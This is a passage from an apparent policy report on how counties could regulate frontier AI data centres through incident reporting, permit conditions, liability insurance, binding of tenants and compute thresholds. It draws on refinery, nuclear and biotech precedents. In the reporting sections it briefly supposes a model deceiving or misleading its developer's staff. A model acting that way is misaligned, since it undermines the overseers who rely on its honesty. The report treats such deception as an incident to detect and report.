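It is much harder to say how much of the improvement came from the ordinance. Contra Costa Health Services' *Industrial Safety Ordinance Annual Performance Review and Evaluation Report* (2022) credits it with improving safety, but describes it as one of four similar programmes that work together. A new federal rule required plants to submit risk plans in June 1999, only months after the ordinance took effect. Plants outside the local ordinances had two of the worst accidents in the period, too few for a useful comparison. The county also acted after an unusually bad decade, so some improvement was likely anyway.

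The one accident that Cheung counted between 2000 and 2020 was at Chevron's Richmond refinery, where a corroded pipe failed in 2012 and about 15,000 people sought medical treatment after the fire. CSB's *Status Change Summary Contra Costa County (Chevron R06)* reports a serious gap in the oversight that should have detected the corrosion. One reason was that the county could not afford enough highly qualified engineers, according to CSB's *Status Change Summary CCC (Chevron R25)*. The county later raised their pay to between about $119,000 and $144,000. A county that wanted to audit an AI developer would have to recruit from a field where salaries are far higher.

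A county could fund this supervision by charging developers fees, as Contra Costa does with its plants. In the 2020–21 fiscal year, Contra Costa's staff spent about 2,668 hours on the ordinance, and the county charged the plants $575,404. A frontier developer could easily pay that much, and the fees could also pay for outside assessors, whom Contra Costa may hire for its audits.

The regular reports may be more useful than the accident reports. Covered plants had 183 overdue recommendations from their hazard analyses in 2019, 148 of them at the Marathon refinery in Martinez. The county could see that one plant was falling behind without waiting for an accident. A permit could similarly require a data-centre operator to report how many repairs from its last security audit were overdue, which would give a thief little help in getting in.

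### Seveso III and the limits of distance

In 1976 a chemical plant near Seveso, in northern Italy, released a cloud of dioxin over nearby towns. The EU's current law on sites that hold dangerous substances, the Seveso III directive of 2012, divides them into two tiers by the quantity held. Operators in both tiers must notify the authorities and have a policy for preventing major accidents. Upper-tier operators must also submit a safety report that identifies possible major accidents and shows that they have taken the necessary measures to prevent them. The authorities must prohibit a site from operating if those measures are seriously deficient.

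The directive also requires governments to consider major accidents when they plan land use. They must control where new hazardous plants go, how existing ones change and what is built nearby, so that over time homes and plants are a suitable distance apart.

Some large data centres qualify because of their fuel. The lower tier for diesel begins at 2,500 tonnes and the upper tier at 25,000. Two days' supply for the 300-megawatt project that did not need Contra Costa's permit weighs about 3,250 tonnes, so the project would be a lower-tier site in Europe. It would not need a safety report, and the authorities would be concerned only with the fuel.

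In Britain, which kept this system after leaving the EU, local planning authorities consult the national Health and Safety Executive when someone proposes to build near a major hazard. The Executive's specialists may advise against the development, but the local authority makes the decision. This lets local authorities act on risks they lack the expertise to judge. They could consult the UK's AI Security Institute about frontier data centres in the same way.

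Such advice would be most useful on the site's security, which depends on the building and who can enter it. It would be less useful on models. The executive's advice on a chemical plant depends on how many people live nearby, but an expert's opinion of a model would be the same wherever it ran, so a single national decision would make more sense than separate local planning decisions.

### Cambridge and recombinant DNA

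Cambridge, Massachusetts, regulated a new technology while national rules were incomplete, as a town might with AI. In 1976 Harvard planned a laboratory for recombinant DNA work, which joins genetic material from different organisms. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) had just issued safety guidelines. As The Press' *One city's concern* (1977) noted, these covered NIH scientists and federally funded university scientists, but not industry.

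The city appointed a review board of residents with no experience in the research. The board heard 75 hours of testimony and deliberated for another 25, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*. It unanimously concluded that the work could proceed under rules slightly stricter than the NIH's. In February 1977, the Cambridge City Council wrote almost all of the board's recommendations into law, making the guidelines binding in the city regardless of who funded the research. The ordinance required institutions to prepare a manual of their procedures, submit it to a city biohazards committee and train their staff.

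Private companies became the main target of regulation in 1981, when the biotechnology firm Biogen was planning to move to the city. The Harvard Crimson's *Council Extends Regulations on DNA* describes a new ordinance requiring annual inspections of large-scale facilities, health checks for employees and advance warning of riskier research. The city also came to require permits. Biogen's officials had said they would be happy to follow the NIH guidelines, and the company did move there. Cambridge Day reports that the committee still operates in what is now a major centre of biotechnology.

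Under the City of Cambridge's current *Recombinant DNA Ordinance* (2022), amendments to the NIH guidelines apply in the city unless its health commissioner acts on them within 60 days. If the NIH abolishes the guidelines, the last version remains binding in Cambridge. A similar clause could keep a federal AI security standard in local permits if a later president withdrew it, as happened to the lease terms in Biden's order.

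The precedent is also encouraging because lay residents reached a sensible decision about difficult science. But they could adopt detailed guidelines that matched containment measures to the danger of each experiment. US law has no equivalent for frontier models. Under SB 53, large developers write their own safety frameworks and can change them if they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. A town that required "compliance with the framework" would be enforcing whatever the developer had most recently written. Cambridge also had a closer connection to the harm than a town has to most harms from AI, because it was protecting its own residents from organisms that might escape from a local laboratory.

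### Reporting within hours

Nuclear plants and refineries have to report much faster than AI developers. Under the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's long-standing rules, which a 2025 executive order directed it to revise, a plant that declares an emergency must notify state and local authorities within 15 minutes and the commission within an hour. Plants have four or eight hours to report less urgent events, such as an automatic reactor shutdown. Many events also require a full written report within 60 days. Contra Costa also requires reports in stages. After a fire at the Martinez Refining Company on 1 February 2025, the company had to follow its immediate alert with a report to the county within 72 hours and further reports every 30 days, according to the Contra Costa Herald (2025).

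California's 15-day deadline looks slow by comparison, but some of the difference is justified. A nuclear operator has instruments and a list of reportable events, so it can usually tell at once whether an event must be reported. A developer whose model has misled staff may need days to establish what the model did and whether it "materially increased" catastrophic risk. A very short deadline would produce many reports that later proved mistaken.

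Reporting a stolen drive or a forced door requires no such analysis. A permit could therefore require physical events at the site to be reported within hours and leave reports about a model's behaviour to the longer deadlines in state and European law. The first notice could be two sentences long, with the explanation to follow.

### What anyone can notice at a data centre

The 2025 Martinez fire also shows how hard it is to hide a chemical accident. The Bay Area Air District's *Incident Report* (2025) records the first complaint from neighbours of an oily smell at about 10:45 a.m., three hours before the refinery sent its alert. The agency was already responding to complaints when the alert arrived.

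People near a data centre would notice a fire, a failed generator or a large police response, and the operator would also know about an intruder in the cooling controls. Theft of model weights over the internet is much harder to detect, because a large model might fill only a few terabytes, which could pass unnoticed in a busy site's encrypted traffic. Evidence that a model had deceived its developer or helped someone make a weapon would be in the developer's logs, which the developer's staff might read in another state.

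A county would therefore depend on the developer to report the incidents that matter most for AI safety. Inspectors could check whether doors lock and whether the company keeps an incident log, but they could not easily tell whether the log was complete. Employees would be a better source. SB 53 protects staff responsible for addressing critical safety risks if they warn the state attorney general or a federal authority, and a permit could require the company to post contact details for those authorities at the site.

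### What a county could do with a report

Contra Costa Health's *Hazardous Materials Incident Notification Policy* (2024) says that reports help responding agencies judge the danger and protect the public. After the 2025 fire, the county issued a health advisory, had the soil tested and hired independent investigators. They named poor oversight of contractors as a root cause. The county could use the findings to demand changes at the plant.

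Some AI incidents would call for a similar response. After a break-in, the county could send police, inspect the building and require better locks. It could do very little about a report that a model had deceived its developer, because there would be no toxic cloud to warn residents about and stopping the model at one site would not stop it elsewhere. The county could forward the report to a state or federal agency, but the developer could have sent it there directly.

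Without a reporting duty in the permit, local officials may never hear about an incident. California's SB 53 does not limit reports to incidents within the state, so a developer must tell California about a critical safety incident at a data centre in Ohio. California may pass the report to its legislature, its governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies, but the law does not mention local governments. An Ohio county that had reserved the right to reopen a permit after a security failure would need its own notice to learn of one.

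Developers have good reason to worry about confidentiality. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law, but that exemption would not protect a copy in an Ohio county's files, and Ohio's own exemptions might not cover all of it. Publishing the full report could help a thief, as with the security plan in the sample zoning condition, and might also raise constitutional objections to compelled disclosure. The county could limit the notice to the date, the type of incident and the agency that holds the full report, and ask to read more only if the incident involved the site.

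Contra Costa County found a way to protect a refinery's secrets and still inform the public about a fire there. According to JEM Advisors' *Incident Investigation and Root Cause Analysis Draft Final Report* (2025), the investigators the county hired signed a non-disclosure agreement with the refinery before they started. They then wrote a report that the county could publish, and revised it after a public hearing. They began in April and finished in September, more than seven months after the fire.

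Companies may also hide mistakes for fear of lawsuits. Contra Costa's ordinance bars anyone from using the conclusions of a root cause analysis as evidence in a suit for damages. A permit condition might not bind a court this way, so a county would probably need a state law. In the EU, the Commission says only that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, and act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* questions whether that principle will hold in practice. Insurers might ask for the same reports, which would give a developer another reason to word them cautiously.

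Duplicate reporting could become a serious burden. If a model ran at sites in twelve counties, each with its own form and deadline, one incident could require twelve local reports on top of those to California, New York and the EU. The engineers who understood the problem would have to spend time on forms when they should be fixing it. Counties might also receive inconsistent accounts, since early reports are often wrong.

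SB 53 partly solves this problem by letting California designate a federal reporting rule at least as strict as its own, so that developers who follow the federal rule also satisfy the state's. Davis Polk notes that New York's new office can approve federal alternatives too. A permit could go further and accept a report to any of the three governments, with a copy of the receipt as proof. The county would need a separate report only for events that its own police, firefighters or inspectors could act on. That would exclude most model incidents but include the theft that California's law misses when nobody is hurt.

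## Liability cover as a permit duty

A permit can require a company to prove that it has the insurance, bond, guarantee or assets to pay for harm it causes. This proof is called financial responsibility. The United States already requires it of nuclear plants and hazardous-waste sites, and a Wisconsin county once demanded extra insurance from an oil pipeline company.

Authorities have a particular reason to require liability cover from data-centre projects. Developers often set up a separate company for each project to own the building and hold the permits. Its buildings and chips may have cost billions of dollars, but its lenders usually have first claim on them. Victims normally cannot collect from the parent company either, unless it was also at fault, because the law treats the two companies as separate. Victims may therefore go unpaid, and the project company has less reason to prevent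 harm that it could not pay for.

### Why a company that cannot pay takes less care

Economists call such a company judgment-proof. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) gave an early analysis of how being judgment-proof affects safety. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell 2005) used a similar model to compare remedies.

In the model, a company spends x a year on care, and the yearly chance of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises. An accident would do harm L, and the company has assets A. Since a court cannot collect more than the company owns, the company chooses the x that minimises

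x + p(x) · min(L, A)

where min(L, A) is the smaller of the two amounts. For society as a whole, the best x is the one that minimises x + p(x) · L. If the company's assets are at least as large as the harm, the two expressions are identical and the company takes the right amount of care. If its assets are smaller, it ignores the part of the harm that it could never pay for.

Suppose a data-centre company would have $500 million left after paying its lenders, and there is a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that it will cause $100 billion of harm. The expected loss is $10 million a year, but the company bears only $50,000 of that because it can lose no more than its $500 million. A safeguard that cost $1 million a year and halved the chance of harm would save society an expected $5 million a year but the company only $25,000, so the company would not buy it.

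The difference grows once the company adjusts its spending. Suppose that doubling the spending always halves the chance of an accident, and that spending $10 million a year brings the chance to 1 in 10,000, so that p(x) = 1,000/x. Spending $10 million is then best for society, at a total cost of $20 million a year in care and expected harm. The best choice for the company is to spend the square root of 1,000 × A, or about $707,000. The chance of a catastrophe then rises to about 1 in 700, and the expected harm to $141 million a year.

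Nobody knows the real shape of p(x) for frontier AI, and the model leaves out other reasons for care, such as reputation. It also assumes that victims can win in court. If thieves stole model weights from a data centre, the landlord might owe nothing for what they did with the weights, and liability insurance pays only what the policyholder owes. A permit can require a company to have the means to pay damages, but state or federal law determines whether it owes any.

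Shavell also found that judgment-proof parties take up risky activities too often, because they do not bear the full expected cost. This matters less here because an extra $10 million a year would hardly change anyone's decision to build an $8.7 billion data centre.

### When compulsory insurance helps

An authority can require a company's insurance and assets to add up to a set amount. In Shavell's model, the effect on care depends on whether the insurer can observe how careful the company is.

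If the insurer can observe how careful a company is, it charges careful companies less. Shavell gives the example of a person with $100,000 who might cause $1 million of harm. Without insurance, lowering the chance of an accident by 0.1 percentage points is worth $100 to that person. With a $500,000 policy, the same reduction also lowers a fair premium by $500. Requiring the data-centre company to hold $1.5 billion in insurance and assets combined would raise its spending on care to about $1.2 million and cut the expected harm from $141 million to about $82 million. Full cover could cut it to $10 million.

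If the insurer cannot observe how careful the company is, the premium does not depend on care, and insurance can weaken the company's incentive to prevent accidents. If the company could pay for a $300 million harm itself, a policy that covers the whole amount removes its financial reason to prevent that harm. Insurers can restore some of that incentive by making the company pay the first part of each claim. For a $100 billion harm, the policy makes little difference to care, because the company would lose everything with or without it, and the premium only slightly reduces what it has to lose.

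Shavell found that in these conditions it may be better to require only a minimum level of assets, which keeps out companies that have less. This also excludes some companies whose work is worth the risk, so the ideal asset requirement in the model is always below the full harm.

Kim and Koh (2019), in *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals*, changed the assumption that care affects the probability of harm. In their model, care affects the size of the harm instead, and it can be best to ban judgment-proof parties altogether. Both assumptions fit frontier AI. Good locks make a theft of model weights less likely, and a developer that notices a theft quickly can warn the authorities and limit the damage.

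Shavell adds that these requirements tend to be undesirable when the victims are a company's own customers, who can consider the risk when they decide what to buy. A permit condition should therefore focus on harm to people who never dealt with the developer, who would probably include most victims of an AI-assisted pathogen or cyberattack.

### Enbridge v. Dane County

Dane County, Wisconsin, made insurance a condition of a zoning permit in 2015. Enbridge, a Canadian company, wanted to enlarge a pumping station there so that its pipeline from Superior to the Illinois border could carry up to 1.2 million barrels of oil a day (WPR, *Wisconsin Supreme Court Backs Enbridge In Dane County Case*). The county's zoning administrator issued an ordinary permit in April 2014, then revoked it about six weeks later because the expansion needed a conditional use permit (Wisconsin Supreme Court, *Enbridge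 Energy Company, Inc. v. Dane County*, 2019).

Dane County had reason to worry about who would pay for a spill. In 2010, oil from another Enbridge pipeline had polluted Michigan's Kalamazoo River in a spill that cost $1.2 billion. WPR's *State Appeals Court Sends Enbridge Pipeline Expansion Back To Dane County* (2018) reported that an insurer was refusing to pay cleanup costs. Enbridge said it would pay for any future spill even if its insurers would not. The county's zoning committee asked staff to look into a surety bond, then hired an insurance expert, David Dybdahl.

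Enbridge would not show Dybdahl its 42 insurance policies, which it said contained trade secrets, but it gave him summaries that he found credible. Its $700 million of general liability insurance covered pollution only if somebody discovered the release within 30 days and Enbridge reported it within 90, so a slow leak might not qualify. Dybdahl thought it "very possible" that Enbridge was already buying all the general liability cover available in the world. He therefore proposed a total of only $125 million, a tenth of the cost of the Michigan spill, including $25 million of separate pollution insurance.

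In April 2015 the committee unanimously approved the permit with 12 conditions. Condition 7 required Enbridge to keep $100 million of its existing general insurance, buy the $25 million pollution policy, and name the county as an additional insured so that the policies would also cover it. Condition 8 set technical specifications for the insurance.

Enbridge appealed to the county board. Before the board heard the appeal, the state legislature passed a budget act that barred counties from requiring the operator of an interstate oil pipeline to obtain insurance if the operator carried general liability cover that included "sudden and accidental pollution liability".

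The county's lawyer concluded that the county could not enforce the two conditions, and the zoning administrator deleted them. The committee ordered him to put them back, with a note about the new law. In December 2015 the board voted 27 to 2 to keep the permit in that form.

Enbridge asked a court to strike out the conditions, while neighbouring landowners sued to enforce condition 7. The trial judge sided with Enbridge. In 2018 the court of appeals reversed, finding that Enbridge had not proved it carried the right insurance, and sent the permit back to the committee. In June 2019 the state supreme court ruled for Enbridge by four votes to one.

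The majority held that Enbridge's policy met the statute's test, and that the statute required a company to "carry" insurance but not to promise to maintain it. Justice Ann Walsh Bradley objected in dissent that a company could then satisfy the law on the day it got its permit and drop the insurance afterwards. The majority thought it unlikely that a pipeline operator would go uninsured.

The Wisconsin court struck out the two conditions and left the rest of the permit in force, because the county had knowingly issued it with unlawful terms when it could have reconsidered. The court declined to follow courts in Connecticut, Hawaii and the District of Columbia, which have sent a permit back to local officials when an unlawful condition was essential to their approval. By the time of the ruling, Enbridge had built the pumping station and finished a $1.5 billion upgrade of the pipeline, according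 to Pipeline & Gas Journal's *Wisconsin Supreme Court backs Enbridge in Dane County case*.

The county lost because of a specific state law, and a legislature could pass a similar one for data centres. The court did not hold that insurance is an improper subject for a zoning condition, and it left open whether a county could still demand proof of the insurance a company already carries. If an insurance condition becomes unlawful while a permit is pending, the town should reconsider the whole permit at once, perhaps asking for a larger spill basin or better alarms instead.

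Dybdahl's method would be harder to apply to AI. He could use a recent spill by the same company as a benchmark, and the harm would have happened along the pipeline. An expert advising a town on the theft of model weights would have no comparable loss from which to calculate a tenth.

### Price-Anderson and the shared cost of a nuclear accident

No single company could buy enough insurance for a severe nuclear accident either. Congress dealt with this in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which combines compulsory cover with a limit on liability.

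The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* describes the liability cover for US nuclear plants as of July 2025. The owner of a plant must buy $500 million of private liability insurance for each site. If an accident causes more damage than that, the owners of all the large reactors in the country share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor. With 95 reactors taking part, this provides about $15 billion. If that is still too little, each owner pays a surcharge of up to 5%, or about $7.9 million per reactor. The total is just over $16 billion.

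The industry owes nothing beyond that amount. Congress has committed to consider whether victims need more help, but not to provide any particular sum. The current Act runs until the end of 2065.

American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies, sells the site policies. The average premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million in 2025. The Congressional Research Service (2025) describes the shared layer as self-insurance by the industry. Owners pay into it only after an accident, in annual instalments that the government adjusts for inflation every five years, according to the American Nuclear Society.

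The system worked well after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in 1979. Insurers advanced living expenses to families who had left the area and reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages. They eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, well within the $140 million of private insurance then available. A county might value prompt payment as much as the size of the fund.

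Price-Anderson is better at compensating victims than at making an individual owner careful. After a $100 billion accident, the owner of the damaged reactor would pay at most about $166 million towards the shared layer and surcharge, the same as the owner of a perfectly safe reactor in another state. In the model's terms, the cap on liability has much the same effect as a shortage of assets. Other pressures, including federal safety rules and the risk of losing a valuable plant, make up for some of the weakened incentive. Owners also have a reason to watch one another, and in 1979 they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects its members' plants.

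Frontier AI has far fewer companies to share the cost than nuclear power does. If five developers had to raise $15 billion after an accident, each would owe $3 billion. That might lead them to watch one another closely, but they are also rivals with secrets to protect, whereas nuclear plants in different regions seldom compete directly. A county could not create a shared fund, because it can neither make companies elsewhere pay into it nor cap what they owe to victims. If Congress created one, a county could ask a data centre's tenant for proof of membership.

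### Minimum cover for hazardous-waste sites

The federal rules for hazardous waste are closer in scale to what a local permit could require. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Liability requirements*, a company that treats, stores or disposes of hazardous waste must have at least $1 million of cover for each sudden accident and $2 million a year in total. Operators of landfills and certain other sites, where pollution may seep out slowly, must have a further $3 million per event and $6 million a year. These amounts exclude legal defence costs.

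Federal officials can raise the required liability cover for a riskier site, or lower it if the company shows that its risks are small. When it revised the rules, EPA (1982) explained that states wanting to run the programme themselves had to adopt substantially equivalent requirements.

The sums are tiny compared with the damage a frontier model could do, but the procedures are useful. A new site must submit proof of cover at least 60 days before it receives any waste, and the operator must notify regulators within 30 days if a claim reduces that cover. A permit could apply the same timetable to a data centre, requiring proof at least 60 days before a tenant first brings in model weights. The duty to maintain cover would also avoid the gap that worried Justice Bradley.

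Instead of buying insurance, companies may offer a surety bond, a letter of credit, a trust fund or a guarantee from another company, or prove that they are rich enough to pay. One version of the financial test requires enough assets in the United States, and net working capital and tangible net worth that are each at least six times the cover. To prove $500 million of cover, a frontier developer would need $3 billion of each. It would have to submit new accounts every year and find another form of cover if it no longer passed.

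### What AI insurance a developer can buy in 2026

Until recently, most business policies did not mention AI. Insurers call this "silent" cover, because they may still have to pay for harm that AI causes. Regulation Tomorrow's *Silent AI risks finally make some noise* (2026) warns that much of this risk is unmodelled and depends on a few developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic. A flaw in one company's model could lead thousands of its customers to make claims at once, whereas insurers normally rely on most customers not claiming in the same year.

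Insurers have responded by excluding AI. The Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for the US market, introduced two optional exclusions that began to take effect in January 2026. Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers asked state regulators to let them exclude AI-related damage from general liability policies, and regulators approved more than 80% of the requests, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. The newsletter P&C Insurance Executive Intelligence reported that the insurer W.R. Berkley has an exclusion for several kinds of professional and management liability that removes cover for any claim arising from anyone's use or development of AI. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) reported that interest in the exclusions was still growing in July.

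A company may not notice that it has lost cover for AI claims. *The End of 'Silent AI'?*, by the law firm Fenwick, explains that insurers are narrowing each type of policy separately, so a company can hold several policies and find that none covers a particular AI claim. Most companies have not bought a policy specifically for AI, according to Erin Kenneally, an insurance specialist interviewed in Hinton's *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (2026). Kenneally has a commercial interest, since her company sells underwriters evidence about AI risks. If a permit required only "general liability insurance", a company could well meet that condition with a policy that excludes AI. Officials would need to read the exclusions, or have an expert do so.

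A small market for AI policies is forming. Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* describes three products:

| Provider | What it offers |
|---|---|
| Munich Re (aiSure) | Guarantees of an AI system's performance, for developers and for companies that use AI internally |
| Armilla | Cover launched in 2025 that depends on continuing checks of the model's quality |
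| Testudo | Liability cover launched in January 2026 for medium and large companies that use generative AI |

These products mainly cover poor performance or the ordinary liabilities of businesses that use AI. None obviously covers a frontier developer whose model helps someone attack a power grid.

Frontier developers have bought some insurance of their own. In October 2025, Semafor reported that OpenAI had obtained cover for emerging AI risks through Aon. One disputed account put the cover as high as $300 million, less than a third of the $1 billion in damage at which an incident can count as catastrophic under California's SB 53. EconoFact reports that some developers have considered setting aside investors' money to pay claims.

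Anthropic told prospective investors in October 2026 that even the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe AI incident, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Anthropic's own insurance had not fully covered a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic also disclosed uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover other parties' losses. After a disaster, those parties could compete with the victims for the company's money.

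The market also fails Shavell's condition that insurers can observe care. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* argues that, without independent evaluations of models, underwriters are pricing uncertainty instead of risk. Two developers might pay the same premium even if only one tested its models properly. Insurers can judge a building's security more easily, because an inspector can check its doors, guards and visitor records. Requiring insurance against physical theft of weights is therefore more likely to improve care than requiring insurance against what a model might do.

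### Proposals for AI liability and insurance

*The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, treats the insurers' withdrawal as a problem for policymakers. CSIS argues that companies adopt better safety practices to get lower premiums, and that these practices can then become industry standards. This is Shavell's favourable case, and it depends on someone producing evidence that insurers can use. Public evaluations of frontier models, like those required by the lease terms in Biden's order, could provide some of that evidence.

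Other scholars would start with liability law. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposed in 2024 that courts award punitive damages for a smaller harm if the developer's conduct had also risked a catastrophe too large to insure. The developer would then pay for the larger risk while it still had money. Weil also proposed compulsory insurance for models with dangerous abilities. The punitive damages approach depends on smaller accidents happening first and revealing the danger, but a model might cause no trouble until somebody uses it to make a weapon.

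Cristian Trout, a researcher on AI insurance, drew on nuclear law in the same year. He would make developers liable for certain critical AI accidents, whether or not they were careless, but only up to a limit that insurers could cover. For losses too large to insure, he suggested that the government act as insurer and charge developers a fee based on their risk. Unlike Price-Anderson's shared layer, this fee would give developers a reason to be careful, provided that officials could estimate the risks well enough to set it.

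A county cannot rewrite liability law or run a national insurance scheme, but it could state in the permit that any cover required by a future federal or state programme will satisfy the local condition.

### Choosing a form of cover

The main forms of cover differ in who bears the cost of an accident and in who has a reason to watch the company.

| Form | Who pays after an accident | Effect on care | Main weakness |
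|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance | The insurer, up to the policy limit | Good if premiums reflect precautions; otherwise it may reduce care | Exclusions, and little cover for AI catastrophes |
| Surety bond | The bond company, which then seeks repayment from the permit holder | Keeps some of the cost on the permit holder | The bond company may look mainly at finances, not safety |
| Parent guarantee | The parent company | Puts the parent's own money at risk | The parent may fail in the same disaster |
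| Pooled fund | All the members | Gives members a reason to watch one another | Each member bears only part of the cost of its own mistakes |

A parent guarantee is the most direct answer to the project-company problem. It costs little until somebody makes a claim, and a parent that might have to pay has a motive to insist on precautions and usually the power to do so. Shavell similarly argues that holding parent companies liable for their subsidiaries improves care when the parent can observe what the subsidiary does.

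However, the parent of a data-centre company may be an investment firm with no influence over the models. The hazardous-waste rules also allow a guarantee from a firm with a "substantial business relationship" with the operator. Under a similar rule, a frontier developer could guarantee its landlord's obligations. The hazardous-waste rules require state officials to confirm that the guarantee is legally enforceable, a precaution that a town should copy.

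A guarantee from a frontier developer is only as reliable as the developer's finances. Anthropic reported $16.3 billion of revenue and an $80.7 billion net loss for the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes. A catastrophe involving a developer's models could also destroy much of its value just when victims needed payment. A letter of credit avoids this problem because the bank has to pay even if the developer is bankrupt. At a 1% annual fee, a $500 million letter would cost $5 million a year, which is small compared with the cost of a 300-megawatt site. But the bank would base its fee on the developer's credit, so better safety tests would hardly lower the fee.

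A county could combine these forms for the 300-megawatt project. It could require ordinary insurance for fires and fuel spills as a site condition. It could also add a security condition requiring $500 million of cover for harm from the theft of frontier model weights, to be in place before any tenant brought such weights in. An insurer, a bank or a financially sound guarantor could provide this cover, and its terms would have to name the theft of weights. If the county also required cover for harm caused by models that nobody had stolen, the requirement would become a model condition, and the developer would have more trouble getting the cover.

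Cover of $500 million would be only half a per cent of a $100 billion harm, but it could pay every successful claim in full after a theft that caused $200 million of damage. The permit would need to make the money available to anyone who won a claim. Naming only the county as an additional insured, as Dane County did, would not be enough, because most of the victims might live elsewhere.

If twelve counties each required $500 million of cover, the developer would need $6 billion, even though it might be guarding twelve copies of the same weights. The hazardous-waste rules let a company cover a group of sites together, and counties could allow this too. One theft could then use up the cover for all twelve sites, so each county would need prompt notice of any claim and a deadline for the developer to restore the cover.

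## Which companies are bound and how compliance is checked

A permit condition binds the company that holds the permit, which is often not the company that trains the models. The holder may be a landlord, a cloud provider or a subsidiary with an unfamiliar name. An authority must write the duty to reach whoever controls the models, and it needs a way to detect breaches.

### The name on the permit

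xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, runs its own data centre in Memphis, called Colossus. Even there, other names appear on the paperwork. The Asthma and Allergy Foundation of America's *Comment re* (2025), a letter opposing the site's air permit, identifies the applicant as CTC Property LLC, an xAI affiliate. The same affiliate applied to run a water recycling plant for the site, according to the Tennessee Department of Environment and Conservation's *Fact Sheet on Water Quality State Operating Permit SOP-24025* (2025). This is the easiest case to deal with, because a county can require the parent company to sign the permit alongside its affiliate.

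Permit conditions are harder to apply to an AI developer that uses a cloud provider's data centre. Amazon built the New Carlisle site for Anthropic, so a permit office would normally deal with Amazon. Anthropic could use the computers under a service contract without leasing any part of the building, and a condition that mentioned only tenants would then not apply to Anthropic. The AI Now Institute advises towns to make applicants name every company behind a project, including shell companies and financiers, but it notes that cloud customers are a separate and much larger group.

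The chain of companies can be even longer on leased sites. At the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, Crusoe built the data centre, Oracle leased it, and OpenAI used the computers. A duty to test models would have to pass through Crusoe and Oracle to reach OpenAI, the only one of the three that could carry it out.

Sometimes there is no frontier developer to name in a permit. The television investor Kevin O'Leary is promoting Stratos, a vast data-centre campus in Box Elder County, Utah. Byron's *Table for 1%, Your Permit Is Ready* describes his approach as securing land, power and permits first, then leasing the whole package to a tenant. KSL's *Stratos Project water application reveals new details on massive data center* reports that the project's water application came from O'Leary Digital Utah DC Sub I, LLC.

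A town can refuse to deal with an unnamed company. Commissioners in Mooresville, North Carolina, would not support a $30 billion project without knowing who was behind it, AI Now reports. Pennsylvania's Executive Order 2026-05 bans nondisclosure agreements for data-centre projects and makes transparency one of the requirements for state permits, according to the Pennsylvania governor's office (2026). But disclosure at the application stage cannot cover a tenant the landlord has not found yet. The sample security condition handles this better because it requires each tenant to provide a signed statement before moving in.

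A developer may also train one model at several sites. In November 2025 Microsoft announced that it had linked data centres in Wisconsin and Atlanta to work on the same training run. If three sites each did a third of the work, none might reach a threshold that counted only its own computing. A permit condition should therefore count all the computing that went into the model, wherever it happened, as California's SB 53 does.

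### Leases, deeds and later owners

In most US states, a conditional use permit runs with the land, so a company that buys the data centre has to follow the same conditions. A contract binds later owners only if it says so and the town files it in the county's land records, where a buyer's lawyer will find it.

Under traditional property law, a promise binds later owners only if it concerns the land itself. A promise to maintain a locked perimeter clearly does, but a court might treat a promise to test AI models as a personal commitment by the company that signed it. Some statutes avoid this problem, such as California's law on development agreements, which makes the agreements binding on successors.

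Foreclosure can also end the agreement if the bank recorded its mortgage before the town recorded the agreement. This matters for data centres because developers borrow heavily to build them. The town should have the bank agree in writing that the safety terms will survive foreclosure. A permit condition is safer because it is a public regulation, which foreclosure generally leaves in place.

The permit could reach tenants and cloud customers by allowing its holder to supply computing only under contracts that repeat the condition. Those contracts should require customers to impose the same terms on anyone they supply. They should also say that the town may enforce the terms, because normally only the parties to a contract can sue over a breach.

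The operator needs a right to disconnect a customer that breaks the condition. Otherwise, the town could punish the operator for a breach it had no power to stop. A frontier developer that rents a whole campus may resist such a clause, and it will have the stronger bargaining position if the operator has already built the campus and has no other tenant for it. The town should settle the wording before it grants the permit.

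### Power, spending or training compute

A condition also needs a threshold that separates frontier AI from ordinary computing. Electrical power is the easiest measure to check, because the utility meters it. Its weakness is that each generation of chips does more computing with the same electricity.

Consider a 100-megawatt site filled with H100s, the Nvidia chips that many developers used in 2023 and 2024. Each needs about 1.4 kilowatts, counting cooling and other overhead, so the site can run about 71,000 of them. An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, but chips spend much of a training run waiting for data, so suppose they achieve 40% of that. The site then performs

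71,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 2.8 × 10¹⁹ operations a second

and reaches 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in SB 53, in about 40 days.

Nvidia's later Blackwell chips need about 1.7 kilowatts each, including overhead, so the same site can run about 60,000 of them. Each performs about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in the same number format. At 40% use, together they perform 10²⁶ operations in about 19 days. The table repeats the calculation for other sites.

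| Total power of the site | Time to reach 10²⁶ operations with H100s | With Blackwell chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10 megawatts | 405 days | 193 days |
| 25 megawatts | 162 days | 77 days |
| 100 megawatts | 40 days | 19 days |
| 300 megawatts | 14 days | 6 days |

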